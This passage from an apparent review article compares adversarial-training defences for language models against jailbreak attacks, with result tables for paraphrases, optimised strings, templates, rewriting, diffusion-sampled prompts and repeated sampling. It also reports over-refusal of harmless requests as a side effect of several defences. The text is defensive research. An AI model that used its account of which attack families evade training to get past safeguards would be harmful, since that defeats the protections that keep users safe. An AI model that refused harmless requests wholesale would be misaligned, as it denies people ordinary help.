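Here x is a forbidden request, e(x) is its list of embeddings, y is a harmful answer and ỹ is a refusal. δ* is the change within the budget that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first term trains the model to prefer the refusal even under this change. The second preserves good answers y′ to ordinary requests x′, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to hidden activations, the numbers that the model's later layers compute.

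Most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, so someone who can only type prompts can't produce them. A small ball around a prompt's embeddings also leaves out most of the prompts that person could type. Resistance to embedding changes therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to text attacks, for the same reason that resistance in one norm doesn't guarantee resistance in another.

Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, tries to cover more ground by searching for embedding changes around paraphrased requests. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x, the training set is

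$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

In the default version, half the training batches start from paraphrases and the other half from the plain request.

### Strings, paraphrases and mixtures

Dékány and colleagues compared these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with weak safety training. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better, except in the last column. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds.

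| Trained on | Paraphrases | Rewriting over several rounds | Human-written templates | Optimised strings | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Optimised strings | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
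| Paraphrases and embedding changes, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Embedding changes around paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

The string-trained model resisted every optimised string, but paraphrases succeeded against it on 65% of requests. The paraphrase-trained model resisted paraphrases but not optimised strings, though it also resisted the more elaborate rewriting attack. String training seemed to transfer well to the rewriting attack too, but the string-trained model answered only a third of the harmless requests, so part of its apparent robustness may be indiscriminate refusal.

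Neither kind of training made the model worse against the other attack than it had been before. If the features conflicted strongly, it should have become worse. Training on paraphrases and embedding changes together kept most of the resistance that each gave separately. The test used only 40 forbidden requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

MixAT, which applies embedding changes to paraphrased requests, worked better than alternating between embedding changes and paraphrases. This was also true on Llama3-8B, where at least one attack succeeded for 25.0% of requests with MixAT and 37.5% with the alternating version. Image classifiers trained on both rotations and ℓ∞ changes were similarly vulnerable to combinations of the two.

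Generating new attacks during training also made the models more robust. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded roughly doubled, reaching 25% for Zephyr-7B and 52.5% for Llama3-8B.

Training on hidden activations was hard to tune. One version answered 93.2% of harmless requests, but at least one attack broke it on 97.5% of forbidden ones. Another reduced that figure to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of harmless requests.

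### Prompts sampled from a diffusion language model

Hu and colleagues found a larger gap using prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model learns the distribution of prompts and answers together, while an ordinary language model learns which answers tend to follow a prompt. The diffusion model can therefore also produce prompts that would plausibly precede a given answer. Hu and colleagues used these prompts both to attack models and to train them. Their method, distributional adversarial training, searches for embedding changes around the diffusion prompts.

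The next table shows attack success rates for Llama3-8B on 100 forbidden requests. "Any attack" also includes asking the plain request many times.

| Trained on | Optimised strings | Rewriting | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Embedding changes | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
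| Activation changes | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.44 |
| MixAT with added strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.54 |
| Diffusion prompts with embedding changes | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |

Embedding-based training stopped repeated sampling completely and cut the success rate of optimised strings from 39% to 4%, but it barely affected diffusion prompts. Training only on diffusion prompts cut their success rate from 98% to 23%, but repeated sampling still worked on 88% of requests.

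Comparing each model with a specialist, as with the image classifiers, shows that the attacks behind these failures can be resisted. The embedding-trained model resisted diffusion prompts on 12% of requests, compared with 77% for the specialist. The diffusion-trained model resisted repeated sampling on 12% of requests, while the embedding-trained model resisted it on all of them. The model trained with the combined method resisted 68% of diffusion attacks and every repeated-sampling attack.

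The combined model was slightly worse than each specialist against the attack that specialist was trained on. Diffusion prompts succeeded 32% of the time against the combined model and 23% against the specialist, while optimised strings succeeded 8% and 4% of the time. With 100 requests, chance could explain both differences. Any conflict between these kinds of robustness is small compared with the gain from training on both.

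The number of attempts matters much as the budget does in image attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time in 20 attempts and more than 99% of the time in 1,000. Hu and colleagues gave the rewriting attack 20 rounds and repeated sampling 1,000 attempts, so those two columns report attacks of different sizes. But 1,000 random variations never broke the embedding-trained model, so a large number of attempts can't by itself explain why diffusion prompts broke it.

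Results were better still on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. At least one attack broke the combined model on 18% of requests, compared with 93% for embedding-based training and 75% for MixAT. This comparison is less clean than the one on Llama3-8B, where the combined and embedding-based methods both searched for 20 steps during training. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method searched for 40 steps and the embedding-based method for 20.

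### Poor search and poor coverage

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to two errors. The first is that training fails to find the worst change near each prompt. The second is that the training prompts represent only a small part of the language that could lead to a harmful answer. They argue that earlier work focused on the first error and neglected the second.

The two errors correspond to two kinds of attack prompt. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model and rarely works on others. Most optimised strings are of this kind. A data-specific prompt is natural text that tends to precede harmful answers, so it often works on several models. When Hu and colleagues tried prompts made for Llama3-8B on five other models, those from the diffusion model transferred far more often than optimised strings or random variations.

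Two further experiments support the coverage explanation. When the number of diffusion prompts used in training rose from 1 to 16 per forbidden request, the success rate of diffusion attacks fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 0.4. The kind of prompt mattered more than the number, since training on 16 prompts chosen for being least effective on the original model left the success rate at 61%, higher than training on a single effective prompt. Similarly, broader adversarial training on images helped only when it covered the region the test attack came from.

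The theory behind the method is less informative. Let M be the largest possible size of the loss, and let τ be the average total variation distance between real prompts and diffusion prompts for the same answer. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Hu and colleagues prove that

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{diffusion}}|\le 2M\tau$$

where each R is the average worst-case loss under one of the two distributions. Both averages lie between −M and M, so their difference can never exceed 2M anyway. Small differences at each token add up over a whole prompt, so τ is probably close to 1 and the bound close to trivial. It also concerns an average over natural prompts. A prompt that people almost never write hardly affects that average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

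The two errors are also harder to separate in the experiments than in the theory. Hu and colleagues set the limit on embedding changes so high that it had no practical effect, and restricted the search only by its number of steps. Without a limit, the set around one prompt includes every other prompt of the same length, so a perfect search for a given harmful answer would find the same maximum from any of them. But the choice of starting prompt did matter, presumably because 20 gradient steps explore only a small region. Some of the "coverage" error therefore comes from the search failing to get from one region of language to another.

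Gradient masking is unlikely to explain most of the model's resistance after embedding-based training, because rewriting and repeated sampling attacks also did much worse after that training, and neither uses the model's gradients.

### Does the combined method generalize?

The comparison with MixAT gives Hu and colleagues' method an important advantage, because they trained it on prompts from a diffusion model and then tested on prompts produced in the same way. MixAT had trained on paraphrases and optimised strings, so diffusion prompts were new to it.

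Diffusion prompts account for MixAT's entire score of 77%. The other four attacks, which include repeated plain requests, have success rates against MixAT that add up to only 10%, so together they could have succeeded on at most 10% of requests. The same calculation for the combined method gives between 8% and 18%. Without diffusion prompts, MixAT might well have scored better than the combined method.

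Hu and colleagues motivate their method with requests rewritten in the past tense or translated into other languages, which had defeated earlier safety training, but their five test attacks include neither. The best evidence that their prompts help against other attacks comes from the model trained on diffusion prompts alone. Optimised strings succeeded on 20% of requests instead of 39%, rewriting on 13% instead of 30%, and repeated plain requests on 4% instead of 33%. The training transferred partially to these three attacks, but it helped little against random variations in spelling.

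Another objection is that some of the robustness may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious, since the model's XSTest compliance fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Lower compliance can't explain the advantage over embedding-based training, because the model trained that way had the same compliance but failed on 88% of requests, compared with 36% for this one. Hu and colleagues also varied the strength of training and found that, at compliance close to the original model's, their method still resisted diffusion prompts about as well as earlier methods did at lower compliance.

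The measured drop in compliance with harmless requests depends on how researchers score the answers. Hu and colleagues give the original Llama3-8B a compliance score of 0.66, while Dékány and colleagues report that it answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests. For MixAT with added strings, the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.46 and 47.6%. The same training therefore appears to reduce compliance by 20 points in the first paper and about 50 in the second.

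Attack success rates also depend on the test. On Llama3-8B, MixAT with added strings failed on 15% of requests under Dékány and colleagues' own seven attacks, and on 77% in Hu and colleagues' test of the released model. The two tests used different requests and judges, but most of the gap came from the diffusion prompts. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers five attack families and seven models, also finds that the ranking of models depends on how researchers measure success.

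### Where embedding-based training transfers well

Embedding-based training performs much better in tests with more conventional attacks. Fu and Wang tested it on six open models with four kinds of optimised string and two attacks that rewrite or reframe the request. On Mistral-7B, training cut the success rate of a standard string attack from 74.6% to 7.4%, and the success rate of an attack in which another model rewrites the request from 56.0% to 12.2%. All six attacks became much less effective, although training had included none of them.

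Mistral-7B also lost much of its usefulness. A judge comparing its answers with an older model's preferred Mistral-7B's 91.0% of the time before the training and 15.8% afterward. Other models lost less. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of string attacks fell from 71.2% to 20.6% and that of rewriting attacks from 46.2% to 15.2%, while the preference rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%. Robustness can therefore transfer from embeddings to text without ruining the model.

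Fu and Wang also offer a theoretical reason for the transfer. They study a simplified linear transformer that solves a regression problem from N examples in its prompt. Training shifts the embeddings of those examples by up to ε. The attacker then shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. The resulting loss is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

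where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If these values stay fixed, a larger ε lowers the bound, so training on embedding changes protects against input changes.

However, the model learns the embedding matrix during training, so its singular values may also change with ε. The attacker in the theory can also shift each example only a limited distance, which resembles adding a string more than rewriting the request in entirely new words. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related 2025 result by Fu and colleagues, in which training on strings of one length protected against much longer ones, but this is also transfer within a single family of attacks.

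Adding embedding changes to training doesn't always help. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. The paper compares ordinary training on a fixed set of text attacks with six methods that add embedding changes. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after ordinary training and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after the other six. For the rest of its experiments, the paper uses text attacks generated during training.

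### Changing the search or changing the place of attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) separated a change of search method from a change of threat model more carefully. Most of its experiments used language models adapted as classifiers, for instance to detect spam, so an attack succeeded if it caused a wrong label, and no judge was needed. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

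Models of every size that were trained on a strong string search also resisted a weaker one. The weaker search added 25 tokens instead of 10, so the threat models were not identical, but both attacks put their tokens at the end of the text. Training on a weak search, which used random tokens, gave much less protection against the strong one. Small models' failure rate under the strong search fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained little. This resembles the failure of one-step training on images, although random tokens don't rely on gradients that the model could distort. The random search found too few harmful inputs.

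When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens, transfer depended on how far they moved them. Large models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came 90% of the way through the text. Smaller models adapted more slowly or stopped improving. No model transferred its resistance well to tokens at the beginning, although the researchers ran that test with only one random seed. Larger models can apparently extend what they learn to nearby positions, but the experiment provides no evidence that size alone would close the gap for attacks that differ more.

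### Training on more attack strategies

If coverage is the main obstacle, training on more strategies should also help against strategies left out of training. *DARWIN* (2026) tests this with a guard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests. An attacker keeps inventing strategies while the guard trains against them. For attack families excluded from training, the attack success rate fell from 54% when the pool held 50 strategies to 26% when it held 200. With a fixed pool of 50 strategies, the rate remained at 49%.

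This is some of the clearest evidence for the coverage explanation in language models, because the attack families used for testing were absent from training. But a quarter of the unseen attacks still succeeded. Attackers with larger pools of strategies could also defeat earlier guards. One with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard trained on 50.

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* also trains an attacker and a defender in turns. After one round, the attacker's strategies succeeded 57% of the time against a model with latent adversarial training, although it had developed them against a different model. *Steering Beyond the Support* tries to avoid relying on known strategies by simulating the internal activations of a successful attack and training against those.

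### AttentionSwitch

Some of the best reported transfer comes from a defence that isn't adversarial training. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns how much to strengthen or weaken the output of 20% of its attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, depending on the prompt. Training uses fixed examples and doesn't generate new attacks against the model as it learns.

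Five models trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples rejected an average of 96.6% of harmful prompts from nine attacks, six of which were absent from training. The number of unseen attacks slightly overstates how well the method transfers, because five of the six were optimised strings and training had included another attack from that family. A more demanding experiment took all the harmful training examples from one family. The table gives rejection rates averaged over the five models, where higher is better.

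| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Human-written templates | Optimised strings | Rewriting | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended models | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Templates only | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Optimised strings only | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |

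Even training on plain forbidden requests, with no attack applied, nearly doubled the rejection rate for rewritten ones. The defended models wrongly refused about 10% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 9% before, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the main result. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples did lead to blanket refusal, with 96.1% of attacks rejected but only 24.6% of ordinary requests answered helpfully.

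The starting models were already fairly resistant, however, rejecting between 43% and 87% of harmful prompts. The standard attacks also didn't take the defence into account. When Obidov and colleagues aimed two attacks directly at the defended models, which had trained only on plain requests, the average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with about 94.7% for the standard versions of the same attacks. On DeepSeek-7B, rejection of optimised strings fell from 92.8% to 71.5%. None of the nine attacks used diffusion prompts or large numbers of random variations, which caused the worst failures in Hu and colleagues' tests.

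AttentionSwitch is still evidence against the explanation from conflicting features. Its weights are frozen, so its resistance must come mostly from distinctions between harmful and harmless requests that the model had already learned. Those distinctions seem to hold whether an attack adds a string, uses a template or rewrites the request, at least until an attacker searches directly for ways around them. If the model had to learn incompatible features for each kind of attack, it would not have made such large gains from 15 harmful examples of a single kind.
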